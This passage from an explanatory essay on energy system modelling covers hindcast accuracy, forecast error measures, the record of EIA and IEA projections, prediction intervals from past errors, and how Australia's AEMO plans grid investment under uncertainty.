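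Most of the extra cost arose after 2004. If the cheapest system's discounted costs were roughly even from year to year, an increase from 5 to 16 per cent means that the real path cost about a third more than the optimum in the last decade. Two unrealistic features of the model probably explain much of this. After 2005, climate policy led companies to build renewable plants, but the model had no climate policy. The solver also had data on the fall in demand after the 2008 financial crisis in advance and let capacity shrink, while real companies kept building. The study also did not correct for end effects, which make late construction look too expensive. The figure of 9 to 23 per cent therefore reflects these simplifications as well as people's departures from the least-cost rule.

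Trutnevyte argues that an emission limit after 2008 would have changed little, because the model built no new plants in those years anyway. That is true only if the existing plants could have met the limit. The model also divided electricity demand into three levels: baseload, shoulder and peak. Trutnevyte does not expect more detail to change the main finding, because most of the deviation came from the choice of gas over coal and nuclear.

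The study also produced 500 near-optimal systems for each draw, which covered the cost of the real path. This was partly built in, because Trutnevyte set the slack at 23 and 17 per cent, the largest deviations observed in the draws. A stricter test would set the slack in advance, for example from another country's data. With such a large slack, the near-optimal capacities of coal, gas, oil, nuclear and imports each varied by 10 to 40 GW, so the real system was not very difficult to cover.

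Researchers can test other types of model in the same way. Kell, Forshaw and McGough (2020) tested an agent-based model, which represents electricity companies as separate decision-makers, against data from a past period. Such tests could show whether dropping the least-cost rule makes a model more accurate, provided that the agent-based and least-cost models use the same input data.

### How to measure the error

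A hindcast produces hundreds of errors, one for each technology and year, and a summary of them can mislead. *Accuracy indicators for evaluating retrospective performance of energy system models* (Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and Trutnevyte, 2022) compared 24 accuracy measures using D-EXPANSE hindcasts for 31 European countries from 1990 to 2019, and recommended five that complement each other.

Ordinary percentage errors treat high and low projections differently. A projection $F$ can be at most 100 per cent below the actual value $A$, but it can be any percentage above it. Symmetric errors divide the difference by the average of the two values instead, and logarithmic errors use their ratio:

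$$
\text{symmetric error}=\frac{F-A}{(F+A)/2},\qquad \text{log error}=\ln\frac{F}{A}
$$

If a country actually had 10 GW of solar, the errors would be:

| Projected capacity (GW) | Ordinary error | Symmetric error | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −90% | −164% | −2.30 |
| 5 | −50% | −67% | −0.69 |
| 20 | +100% | +67% | +0.69 |
| 100 | +900% | +164% | +2.30 |

With ordinary errors, a projection ten times too high seems ten times worse than one ten times too low. A modeller who chose between two models by their average ordinary error would therefore tend to choose the one with lower projections.

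Three of the five recommended measures use symmetric errors. The first averages the errors with their plus and minus signs, which shows whether a model is usually too high or too low. Because an error of 67 per cent too high in one country and 67 per cent too low in another would average to zero, the second measure averages the sizes of the errors without their signs. The third takes the median size, which a few extreme values hardly affect. The fourth squares the logarithmic errors before averaging them, which gives large errors more weight. The fifth, growth error, compares modelled growth with actual growth.

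Even these five can hide important differences. If a model builds no solar at all, its symmetric error is −200 per cent whether the country had 0.1 GW or 50 GW, so readers also need the error in gigawatts.

The same three researchers then used hindcasts to choose between versions of the model. *Hindcasting to inform the development of bottom-up electricity system models* (2023) tests the effect of adding price-responsive demand and technology costs that fall with deployment. The model built too little renewable capacity, especially solar, in many countries. Letting costs fall with global deployment reduced this error in some countries but did not always reproduce a technology's breakthrough. Price-responsive demand also helped in some countries but not others. Extra features can make a model more realistic in theory without making it more accurate, so each is worth testing.

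### European electricity from 2020 to 2024

Karkossa, Saretta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Optimal Dispatch Models Recreate Reality?*, tested PyPSA-Eur, an open model of the European power system, on a period that included the pandemic and the 2022 energy crisis. They entered actual hourly demand for 35 countries and compared the model's electricity prices with market prices. The table shows the average symmetric error, ignoring signs, for the European price:

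| Set-up | 2020–2024 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fuel and CO2 prices, one year of foresight | 53.5% | 96.7% |
| Actual fuel and CO2 prices, one year of foresight | 21.3% | 22.6% |
| Actual fuel and CO2 prices, two weeks of foresight | 20.76% | |

An error of 20.76 per cent means, for example, that the model gives a price of 81 or 123 euros when the actual price was 100. Most of the improvement came from using actual fuel and CO2 prices, which nobody knew in advance. A planner modelling 2022 a few years earlier would have been much closer to the situation in the first row.

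Shortening the model's foresight to two weeks brought only a half-point improvement, which depended on a correction to prices. The model required reservoirs to end each two-week window at the level where they started, so Norway could not save water from one season for another. In some windows, the solver left up to a quarter of Norwegian demand unmet, and Karkossa and colleagues replaced the resulting extreme prices. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that a two-week window is more realistic.

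The model was less accurate about which plants ran. In 2022, it used much less gas and more coal than most countries did. In Germany, the modelled gas plants were idle for most of the year, while the real ones ran almost constantly. Karkossa and colleagues list several possible reasons, such as long-term fuel contracts and plants that have to run because they also supply heat. The model also produced a price spike of about 600 euros per MWh in Spain in August 2022. This spike never happened because the Spanish and Portuguese governments had capped the gas price used in the electricity market.

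These errors concern operation, because Karkossa and colleagues entered each year's renewable capacity and the conventional plants of 2020 as fixed inputs. The British model built too few gas plants, an error that cannot occur when capacity is fixed. To test investment as well, they would have to start from an earlier year's plants and let the solver choose new ones. Accurate prices would still help such a model, because prices determine how much a new plant earns.

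### The record of US projections

Comparing old projections with what happened tests a model and its assumptions together. The longest well-documented series of projections comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency. Its *Annual Energy Outlook* uses a large model of the national energy system. The main projection, the reference case, assumes that current laws stay unchanged.

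EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) compares reference cases since 1994 with what happened up to 2021. The next table shows the average absolute error and, in the last four columns, the standard deviation of the errors at different horizons, counted from the first year each edition projected.

| Quantity | Average error | Projections that were too high | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
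|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sales | 7.4% | 71% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Total energy use | 9.2% | 81% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.1% |
| Energy-related CO2 | 14.6% | 80% | 3.2% | 7.2% | 12.2% | 16.0% |
| Coal use | 36.0% | 80% | 5.3% | 21.4% | 41.3% | 61.6% |
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 5.3% | |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% | 11.5% | 22.8% | 15.0% | |
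| Solar generation | 46.2% | 20% | 12.3% | 11.8% | 6.0% | |

Total demand is much easier to project than the mix of sources. People keep cars, boilers and factory equipment for many years, so energy use changes slowly. Errors in the mix can also cancel out in the total. If a model projects 50 TWh from coal and 10 TWh from gas, but each supplies 30 TWh, the projected total is still correct. The EIA's projections erred in opposite directions for these two fuels, with coal generation too high 98 per cent of the time and gas generation too low 92 per cent of the time.

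Prices were even harder to project, with average errors of 46 per cent for crude oil and 47 per cent for the gas that power plants buy. The oil price errors also changed direction. The 2000 edition's projection for 2008 was 72 per cent too low after adjusting for inflation, while the 2012 edition's projection for 2016 was 217 per cent too high.

The standard deviation of the solar errors shrinks at longer horizons, but it measures only how much the errors differ from each other, so this doesn't necessarily mean that EIA projected solar better ten years ahead than one year ahead. If three projections are 88, 90 and 92 per cent too low, their standard deviation is just 2 percentage points, although all three are badly wrong. Few editions have reached the longer horizons, and most solar projections were too low. EIA adds that the percentages are large partly because solar started from a small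 base. The average miss was 38 TWh a year, compared with 1,474 TWh of gas generation in 2021.

Some of the demand error came from the economic forecasts that EIA uses as inputs. The 2001 edition assumed that the US economy would grow by 3.0 per cent a year from 2000 to 2019, but it grew by 2.1 per cent. Over 20 years, that difference makes the projected economy about 21 per cent larger than the real one. A hindcast using actual growth would remove this error, so the remaining error would better reflect the model itself.

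The latest review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), no longer gives tables of percentage errors, but it confirms the pattern. Energy use was lower than projected, coal declined faster, and wind and solar grew faster. EIA attributes the renewable errors to falling costs, more productive turbines and panels, and tax credits that Congress kept extending. The main cause of the natural gas errors was the rapid progress of shale drilling after about 2008.

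### The IEA and solar power

The IEA has a similar record globally. The solar news site pv magazine describes a study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, which found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for renewables, especially solar, were far too low. Teske, in *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000 2020*, adds that the IEA overestimated fossil fuels, nuclear power and carbon capture. Russo, in *The European power sector toward 'Net Zero by 2050'*, compares the 2010 *Outlook* with events up to 2024 and also finds that it projected too little renewable power and too much fossil fuel. The three reviews check many of the same projections, so their agreement supports these findings but adds little independent evidence.

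According to Energy Bulletin, the IEA projected in 2000 that the world would have 18 GW of solar by 2020. pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports that the IEA estimated new solar plants in 2025 alone at nearly 600 GW.

Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, describes how the error kept recurring. Each year, the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data, then projected that yearly installations would stay at about that level. Suppose the world installs 100 GW this year and installations really grow by 30 per cent a year:

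| Period | Total if installations stay at 100 GW a year | Total if they grow by 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Next 5 years | 500 GW | 1,176 GW |
| Next 10 years | 1,000 GW | 5,540 GW |

These projections relied on a wrong assumption about growth, so better data alone would not have fixed them. Updating the starting point corrects last year's error but leaves that assumption unchanged.

pv magazine's *Has the International Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) quotes the IEA describing its model at the time as a "large-scale simulation tool" meant to replicate energy markets. It was not a cost optimisation of the kind described at the start. Simulation models can evidently fail to project a breakthrough too, so replacing the least-cost rule is not enough to avoid this kind of error.

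Even after a long run of projections that were too low, the next one may not be. In October 2025, the IEA cut its forecast of renewable growth for 2025 to 2030 by 5 per cent, mainly because it expected less solar. It still expected 3.6 TW of new solar in that period. Raising the previous forecast to correct for the IEA's usual underestimate would have moved it further from the new one, but we will not know whether the raised or the new forecast was closer to actual installations until 2030.

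### Turning past errors into ranges

Past errors can tell users how much to trust a new projection. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, collected the errors of earlier EIA outlooks for 18 quantities, such as oil production and electricity sales. They grouped the errors by how far ahead the projection was, then placed the spread of these errors around the newest projection. If $\hat y$ is the projection and $\varepsilon$ a past relative error, the corresponding actual value is

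$$
y=\frac{\hat y}{1+\varepsilon},\qquad\text{where}\quad \varepsilon=\frac{\hat y-y}{y}
$$

Suppose planners in the small example's region project demand of 100 TWh in ten years, and their projections are as accurate as EIA's for electricity sales. The standard deviation of the errors at that horizon is 8.6 per cent. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of zero, or about 16.9 per cent either way. The 95 per cent range for demand is then $100/1.169$ to $100/0.831$, or 86 to 120 TWh.

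Across this range of demand, wind stays at its limit of 60 TWh in the model, while solar supplies between 26 and 60 TWh and the annual cost varies from about 4,600 to 6,600 million euros. This variation comes entirely from uncertainty about demand, since the cost assumptions and resource potentials stay the same.

Prices can triple but cannot fall by more than 100 per cent, so Kaack and colleagues used logarithmic errors for them. On this scale, the errors in EIA's projections of the inflation-adjusted gas price ten years ahead have a standard deviation of 0.66. To get the 95 per cent range, the projected price is therefore divided and multiplied by $e^{1.96\times0.66}$, or about 3.6. A projected price of 30 euros per MWh would have a range of 8 to 109 euros.

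Kaack and colleagues estimated the spread from earlier outlooks and tested it on the editions from 2003 to 2014, excluding 2009. They scored each range on how well it matched later events and how narrow it was, since a very wide range could include almost anything. A normal distribution fitted to past errors did best for nine of the 18 quantities, and it described the uncertainty significantly better than EIA's alternative scenarios for all 18. On average, the range between the highest and lowest scenarios contained only 14 per cent of the actual values. EIA meant those scenarios to show the effect of a few assumptions, so readers who treated them as limits on what could happen misused them.

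EIA's latest outlook projects that US electricity demand will grow by 0.9 to 1.6 per cent a year to 2050, depending on the scenario, according to a release reprinted in RealEstateRama's *EIA releases the Annual Energy Outlook 2026*. If growth were steady, the scenarios would lie within about 5 per cent of their midpoint after 15 years. Past errors over that horizon give a wider 95 per cent range, from 19 per cent below the projection to 32 per cent above it. A utility that tested its plans only against the published scenarios would probably underestimate the risk of building too much or too little.

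Kaack and colleagues also tried correcting projections for their past bias, but this usually made them less accurate because the bias can reverse, as the oil price errors show. They therefore recommend centring the range on the new projection for most quantities. For 10 of the 18 quantities, assuming no change from the latest value was more accurate than EIA's reference case. This result reflects the test period, when US electricity sales hardly grew, more than the value of models in general.

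For solar, a centred range based on the standard deviation would have failed badly. With EIA's figure of 6 per cent for ten years ahead, the range would extend only about 12 per cent either side of a projection, even if earlier projections had missed most of the growth. One remedy is to average the squares of the errors themselves instead of the squares of their differences from the mean. In the example with errors of 88, 90 and 92 per cent, this gives a typical error of 90 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

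Wen, Jaxa-Rozen and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic uncertainty forecasting in electricity system models in 31 European countries*, built uncertainty ranges from hindcast errors instead of errors in published projections. In one example, they used errors from 1990 to 2010 to build the ranges and data from 2011 to 2019 to test them. The best method differed between technologies. For gas generation, they used the past errors directly. For solar capacity, they used Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a known standard deviation. It requires 4.5 standard deviations on each side to guarantee 95 per cent coverage, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution. The resulting range is more than twice as wide, which seems appropriate for solar because its past is such a poor guide to its future.

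### If a scenario is not a forecast

Both agencies object to this kind of scoring. The IEA says its scenarios are not forecasts, and EIA describes its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) as a tool for studying alternative futures, "not a set of predictions". If a scenario assumes that tax credits will expire and Congress extends them, the scenario may still have been right about what would have happened without the extension.

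This objection about the reference case is fair, and it explains part of the solar and wind error, but much less of the error in oil and gas. EIA also publishes a case with larger oil and gas resources and faster technical progress, yet in some years actual gas production exceeded even that case. Shale drilling improved faster than either case assumed, mainly because of technology. The objection also doesn't explain the mistaken forecasts of economic growth.

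A scenario can also be logically sound but a poor basis for decisions. Governments will almost certainly change some energy laws over 25 years, so a projection that assumes current laws will stay the same describes an unlikely future. Many companies and officials still use it as a forecast, partly because agencies present it first. They need to know how far actual outcomes have usually differed from such projections, whatever the reason.

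Modellers can separate the effect of policy from other errors in two ways. They can rerun the old model with the policies that governments actually adopted, as in a hindcast. This requires access to the model, and according to the 2020 article in pv magazine, outsiders could not see how the IEA's model worked. EIA publishes its assumptions and documentation, which makes such a check easier. Agencies can also publish results for several policies in advance, so that reviewers can later score the scenario whose conditions came closest to events. For example, EIA projects in its 2026 outlook that coal generation will almost disappear if the government enforces the 2024 emission rules for power plants, and that some will remain without those rules.

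Neither approach works perfectly, because policies also respond to the energy system. Governments may extend subsidies because solar has become cheap, or cap the price of gas because it has become expensive. A wrong cost projection then leads to a wrong policy assumption, and the two errors cannot be fully separated.

### Does past accuracy carry over?

Ranges based on past errors assume that future errors will come from the same distribution. Kaack and colleagues warn that this may not hold, because both the energy system and the forecasting methods change. For example, in an older review, EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, the average error in projections of US petroleum consumption was 2.9 per cent by one measure and 1.8 per cent by another. In the 2022 review, it was 10.5 per cent.

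For net petroleum imports, the average error rose from 6.4 or 3.6 per cent to 488 per cent. That figure exaggerates the problem. The United States went from importing to exporting, so the actual value passed close to zero, where even a small error is a huge percentage. The later review also covers projections made further ahead. Even so, someone who relied on the older error figures would have been far too confident about net imports, which EIA had previously projected well.

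Electricity demand may be going through a similar change. In the test by Kaack and colleagues, assuming no growth predicted US sales well. According to the EIA release, demand has since grown by 2.1 per cent a year over the past five years, and data centres are becoming the main source of growth. A planner who had chosen the method with the best record would have missed this growth.

Old projections also provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. EIA has published outlooks for more than 30 years, but a single recession or drilling boom affects the errors of many editions. Kaack and colleagues found that errors at long horizons were strongly correlated from one edition to the next. They limited their analysis to 12 years ahead because too few projections had run longer, and EIA's published table stops at 15. Neither covers the 24-year horizon of a plan made in 2026 for 2050.

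The transition may weaken some of the patterns that made demand predictable. Total energy use has been easy to project because people replace equipment slowly and usually with something similar. A switch to electric cars and heat pumps would end that pattern, so accurate past projections of total energy use are weak evidence that models can predict how much electricity a country will need. No hindcast covers a period in which a large economy cut its emissions to almost zero.

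Historical tests are still informative because some cover periods of rapid change, such as Britain's switch to gas after privatisation. The hindcast missed much of that switch even with the actual costs and demand. Trutnevyte expects that the gap between real systems and the cheapest ones may grow because the planned transition is so radical. A strict emission limit could reduce the gap for fossil fuels, since it leaves fewer options, but no historical test can settle this. Planners could reasonably treat the ranges from past errors as a minimum. In the region with projected demand of 100 TWh, they would first test their system at 86 and 120 TWh, then at values outside that range.

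## Whether a single model can forecast, prescribe or only explain

Modellers and planners draw different conclusions from past errors. Some want modellers to offer explanations instead of projections. Planners reply that they still need figures to decide, for example, how large a power line should be. Others want figures with probabilities, or plans that would work reasonably well in many futures.

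### "Insights, not numbers"

The first of these positions goes back to the oil crises of the 1970s. In *Modeling for insights, not numbers*, Huntington, Weyant and Sweeney (1982) argued that focusing too much on detailed results had made large models less useful to policymakers. They drew on the Energy Modeling Forum, which Stanford University set up in 1976 to bring together model builders and users. Its working groups compared several models on one topic, such as oil supply, and explained the results with a much simpler framework.

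The standard example is Project Independence, President Nixon's November 1973 goal of making the United States independent of foreign energy by the end of the decade. The economist William Hogan reports in *Predictions, Prescriptions, and Policy* that government modelling showed this would be prohibitively expensive. At best, an aggressive programme might eliminate oil imports for a short time around 1985. The modelling also supported a simple argument that if supply falls short, prices rise, people use less energy and companies produce more, so there is no permanent gap for the government to fill with subsidies. Officials could follow this argument without trusting any particular import figure. Hogan thinks it helped to defeat a proposed $100 billion subsidy programme, but concedes that such cases do not prove that modelling influenced policy.

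Insights can also turn out to be wrong. The same studies concluded that shrinking oil reserves would make the United States import more and more oil, which was plausible until shale drilling helped turn the country into a net exporter. The argument about prices has held up much better.

Huntington (2021), in *Model Evaluation for Policy Insights*, still sees models mainly as tools for learning. They disappoint people who want a single number for something very uncertain, such as the benefits of limiting climate change. But they can show which unknowns matter most and are therefore worth researching.

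### Explanations instead of projections

Elder and colleagues go further. They consider projections inherently unreliable and argue that no model can justify telling society what to do. Their invented example of a policy that reduces the risk of investing in wind power distinguishes four kinds of claim:

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | With the policy, the model built 20 to 50% more onshore wind |
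| Prediction | The policy would increase onshore wind capacity by 20 to 50% |
| Recommendation | Governments should adopt the policy |
| Explanation | Lower risk reduces interest rates, which makes onshore wind more cost-effective |

The description is only about the model. To turn it into the prediction, a modeller has to assume that the model includes everything important, which nobody can check against 2050 yet. The explanation is easier to test because a banker can judge whether the policy would lower interest rates without knowing anything about the model.

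Before publishing an explanation, modellers should try to show that the result comes from a bug, their own data or the way they represented the system. Elder and colleagues praise a study by Cano Renteria, Schwartz and Jenkins, whose model built less wind, battery and gas capacity when nuclear plants could store heat. The study traced this to the plants' hourly operation, an explanation that an engineer can check without running the model. A nuclear plant can store heat at midday, when solar power is cheap, and use a larger turbine to generate more electricity when demand is high, so the system needs fewer batteries.

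The main weakness of an explanation is that it gives the direction of an effect but not its size. A government that knows lower interest rates help wind power still doesn't know whether a loan guarantee is worth its cost. Two valid explanations can also point in opposite directions. Cheaper loans encourage companies to build wind farms, but more wind farms lower the electricity price on windy days, which discourages further building. Finding out which effect is larger requires quantifying both. Elder and colleagues accept that decision-makers often need a clear recommendation quickly, and they know of no study, including their own, that follows all their principles.

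### What the number of inputs proves

Part of their case against projections is that a model of an energy system has too many uncertain inputs. If each of $N$ independent inputs has a probability $p$ of taking an extreme value, the chance that at least one does so is

$$
P=1-(1-p)^N
$$

For normally distributed inputs and a surprise of more than two standard deviations, $p$ is 4.6 per cent, so 15 inputs give the even chance mentioned earlier. For three standard deviations, $p$ is about 0.3 per cent, and an even chance takes around 250 inputs. Elder and colleagues mistakenly print this probability as 0.003 per cent, which would make the chance with 250 inputs less than 1 per cent, but their conclusion uses the correct value.

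The result depends heavily on the inputs being independent. If the 250 inputs form 15 groups whose members always move together, the chance of at least one three-standard-deviation surprise falls from about 49 to 4 per cent. The total cost can still be more uncertain, because errors cancel out less when costs rise together, like those of solar and nuclear in the earlier example.

A surprise in an input also matters only if that input affects the result. In the small example, nuclear power could cost far more than 62 euros per MWh without changing the cheapest mix, which contains none. Even if all 250 inputs affect total cost equally, a three-standard-deviation surprise in one of them moves the total by only about a fifth of the total's standard deviation. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that correlated or unimportant inputs weaken their argument.

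The calculation therefore shows that something will probably surprise the modellers, but this doesn't mean their result will be wrong. Total cost can be fairly predictable even if almost every input is slightly off. The technology mix is harder to predict because it can change abruptly when one cost crosses a threshold.

Past projections give a better reason for doubt, because the unexpectedly fast fall in solar costs alone overturned many of their results. The main problem was that modellers had given this influential input too narrow a range, which can happen as easily in a model with ten inputs as in one with 250.

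Elder and colleagues also describe a thought experiment about uncertainties outside the model. Someone presses a button and sees that each press adds one to a number on a screen. On the way out, they notice a long row of rooms with other buttons. They know what their own button does, but they cannot predict the number after other people press the others. Similarly, a model can show how a carbon price affects coal plants without predicting how much coal a country will burn in 2050.

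### How Australia plans its grid

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has to plan power lines despite this uncertainty. Every two years, it publishes a plan for the electricity market that serves eastern and south-eastern Australia. Its *2026 Integrated System Plan* (2026) runs to 2050 and combines five kinds of model. One chooses the investments, and another checks whether the resulting system can meet demand in every hour or half-hour.

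AEMO (2026) examined about 1,000 combinations of lines, power plants and storage and shortlisted 34. It tested these in three scenarios against a system with no new lines beyond those already under way. The chosen path adds 6,000 km to a network of 44,000 km. It estimates that the new lines bring an average net benefit of 28 billion Australian dollars across the scenarios, with 26 billion from avoided costs and 2 billion from lower emissions. In the main scenario, the lines account for about 6 billion of the 106 billion dollars of investment to 2050.

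AEMO states in a disclaimer that its plan does not recommend any investment. This is accurate for power plants, since private companies decide whether to build them. But the plan has legal consequences for power lines. A large line cannot continue through the approval process until AEMO lists it as "actionable" or a similar state scheme approves it. The company behind an actionable line then usually compares it with alternatives before the regulator approves the spending.

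Planners can defend this use of models by arguing that they would need assumptions about demand and costs anyway, and that a model makes those assumptions explicit and applies them consistently. Hogan makes a similar reply to the energy analyst Amory Lovins, who objected that formal models cannot deal with surprises. Hogan argues that Lovins's own approach made it hard for others to separate predictions from prescriptions and reproduce them. This is a good reason to use a model, but it is not evidence that the model's figures are accurate.

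One weakness of the Australian plan as a forecast is that all three scenarios assume governments meet their targets, including 82 per cent renewable electricity by 2030. That would take about 18 GW of new wind power, but AEMO reports only about 9 GW in the connection process. Wind and solar projects have taken around four years on average to get from application to full output, which means many of those that had not applied by mid-2026 would probably be too late.

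The Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC), which sets the market's rules, was asked to require AEMO to also model a baseline without state policies. The complaint behind the request was that the plan does not adequately allow for states missing or changing their targets (AEMC, 2026). In July, AEMC decided against a new rule because the planned lines help make the targets achievable, but it encouraged AEMO to strengthen its sensitivity analysis (AEMC, 2026). A baseline would still be useful because it would show how much of the 28-billion-dollar benefit depends on the targets. AEMO could publish one and keep the targets in the plan itself. AEMC is separately reviewing whether the plan should serve other purposes in future (AEMC, 2026).

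### One finding stated in three ways

The finding about power lines can be a forecast, a recommendation or an explanation, and each version needs different evidence:

| Version | Statement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | The new lines will save 28 billion dollars | Probabilities for demand, costs, policies and construction delays, and a good record with similar forecasts |
| Recommendation | Australia should build the lines | Comparison with other options in many futures, and a judgement about aims other than cost |
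| Explanation | Lines reduce costs by reaching better wind and solar sites and letting states share power | Weather data, price differences between states, and the effects of lines already built |

Nobody will ever be able to check the forecast completely, because the saving is measured against an Australia that never builds the lines.

The recommendation needs less precision. If the lines cost twice as much as planned, the extra cost of about 6 billion dollars would still be far less than the 28-billion-dollar benefit. AEMO also tested a future in which power plants and lines are both late and more expensive, and found that the lines became more valuable. But a recommendation also depends on what people want. Lombardi and colleagues point out that a decentralised system may cost more but still be attractive because it keeps more income in the region or is politically simpler to build. They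 propose that every modelling study briefly state its main assumptions and deficiencies, including such value judgements.

The explanation is easier to support than a forecast or a prescription. If electricity is often cheap in one state and expensive in its neighbour, a line between them can reduce costs, and anyone can check the prices. The four-model US study also found that costs in 2050 were 4.6 per cent higher without new lines between regions. An increase is to be expected, however. Lombardi and colleagues note that cost optimisation favours large, connected systems by design, because forbidding new lines removes options from the solver and can never make the cheapest system cheaper. The size of the increase is the useful finding, but it again depends on the model's numbers.

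### Probabilities or robust decisions

Supporters of probabilistic forecasts argue that planners weigh possible futures anyway and should do so openly. Way and colleagues' cost forecasts show that probabilistic forecasting is feasible where long records exist. No comparable record shows how often governments keep a target set 25 years ahead, so planners have to rely on judgement. For the Australian plan, AEMO (2025) asked 25 people from the energy sector how likely the main assumptions were. The resulting weights were 46 per cent for the middle scenario and 27 per cent each for slower and faster change. None of the three scenarios has governments missing their targets, so that outcome gets no weight.

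Robust decision making does not require probabilities. Analysts test each plan in many possible futures and look for a plan that gives acceptable results in most or all of them. They often measure regret, which is how much more a plan costs than the best plan for the future that occurs.

Suppose the region in the small example has to decide now how to supply the 40 TWh that wind cannot. Nuclear power costs 62 euros per MWh, but solar with storage may turn out to cost 50, 60 or 75 euros. The table gives annual costs in million euros and uses the Australian weights for the average, with 46 per cent for the middle case:

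| Plan | Solar costs 50 | Solar costs 60 | Solar costs 75 | Weighted average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 TWh of solar | 5,000 | 5,400 | 6,000 | 5,454 | 520 |
| 20 TWh of each | 5,240 | 5,440 | 5,740 | 5,467 | 260 |
| 40 TWh of nuclear | 5,480 | 5,480 | 5,480 | 5,480 | 480 |

The all-solar plan has the lowest average cost, and the even split has the smallest maximum regret. A planner who wants to limit the highest possible cost would choose all nuclear. Each choice is reasonable, so robust decision making still requires a judgement about which risks matter most. Elder and colleagues include this ambiguity among the criticisms they collect from the literature, along with the influence of the futures that analysts consider plausible. If the highest solar cost were 63 euros instead of 75, the all-solar plan would have a maximum regret of only 40 million euros and would clearly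 be best by that measure. Leaving out the 75-euro case therefore has much the same effect as giving it a probability of zero.

The weighted average is just as sensitive. Moving three percentage points of probability from the cheapest solar case to the most expensive one makes the all-nuclear plan cheaper on average than the all-solar plan, and no group of experts can judge probabilities that finely. It therefore makes sense to calculate both measures and check whether the same plan comes out best on both.

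Sometimes a finding holds in so many futures that the choice of method hardly matters. Elder and colleagues cite work by Sepulveda and others, who ran 912 cases with extreme but plausible inputs. In every case, firm low-carbon power lowered the cost of a decarbonised electricity system. This power comes from plants that can run whenever needed without adding much CO2. As with power lines, an extra option cannot make the cheapest system more expensive, so the size of the saving in the least favourable cases is more informative than the fact that costs fell.

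### Decisions that planners can revise

Planners can postpone some decisions about 2050. Suppose the region needs only half of the 40 TWh at first and the other half in ten years, when planners will know whether solar costs 50 or 75 euros per MWh. If both prices are equally likely, committing now to solar for the second half costs an average of 1,250 million euros a year, and committing to nuclear costs 1,240 million. Waiting and then choosing the cheaper option costs an average of 1,120 million, 120 million a year less than committing to nuclear.

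Reactors take many years to build, so the region would have to prepare a site and permits in the meantime. This is worthwhile if it costs less than the 120 million euros a year it saves. AEMO takes into account the value of similar "early works", which improve the cost estimate for a transmission line or keep its completion date achievable before anyone commits to building it.

The Australian plan's assumptions also changed quickly. Between the December 2025 draft and the June 2026 final version, AEMO cut its estimate of the current cost of pumped hydro storage from 6,500 to 4,400 dollars per kW. It also raised its 2050 forecast for home batteries and similar storage from 27 to 35 GW. AEMO lists 12 line projects for action now and leaves others for later editions.

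Usher and Strachan's study of Britain calculated a plan for nine possible futures at once. It found that short-lived equipment such as cars and boilers helps a country adapt because people replace it fairly often. Power lines and reactors last for decades, and a line that turns out too small may be expensive to enlarge.

Sensible short-term decisions can still lead to a bad long-term result. Fuso Nerini and colleagues optimised a model of Britain over 20-year periods, revising the decisions every ten years. The resulting plan delayed infrastructure for electric and hydrogen vehicles and relied on hybrids and natural gas vehicles instead. Transport then emitted about 20 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year more than with perfect foresight, because the new vehicles could not spread fast enough once they were needed. Planners can reduce this risk by calculating the whole route to 2050 at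 every revision, but committing only to projects that have to start before the next revision.
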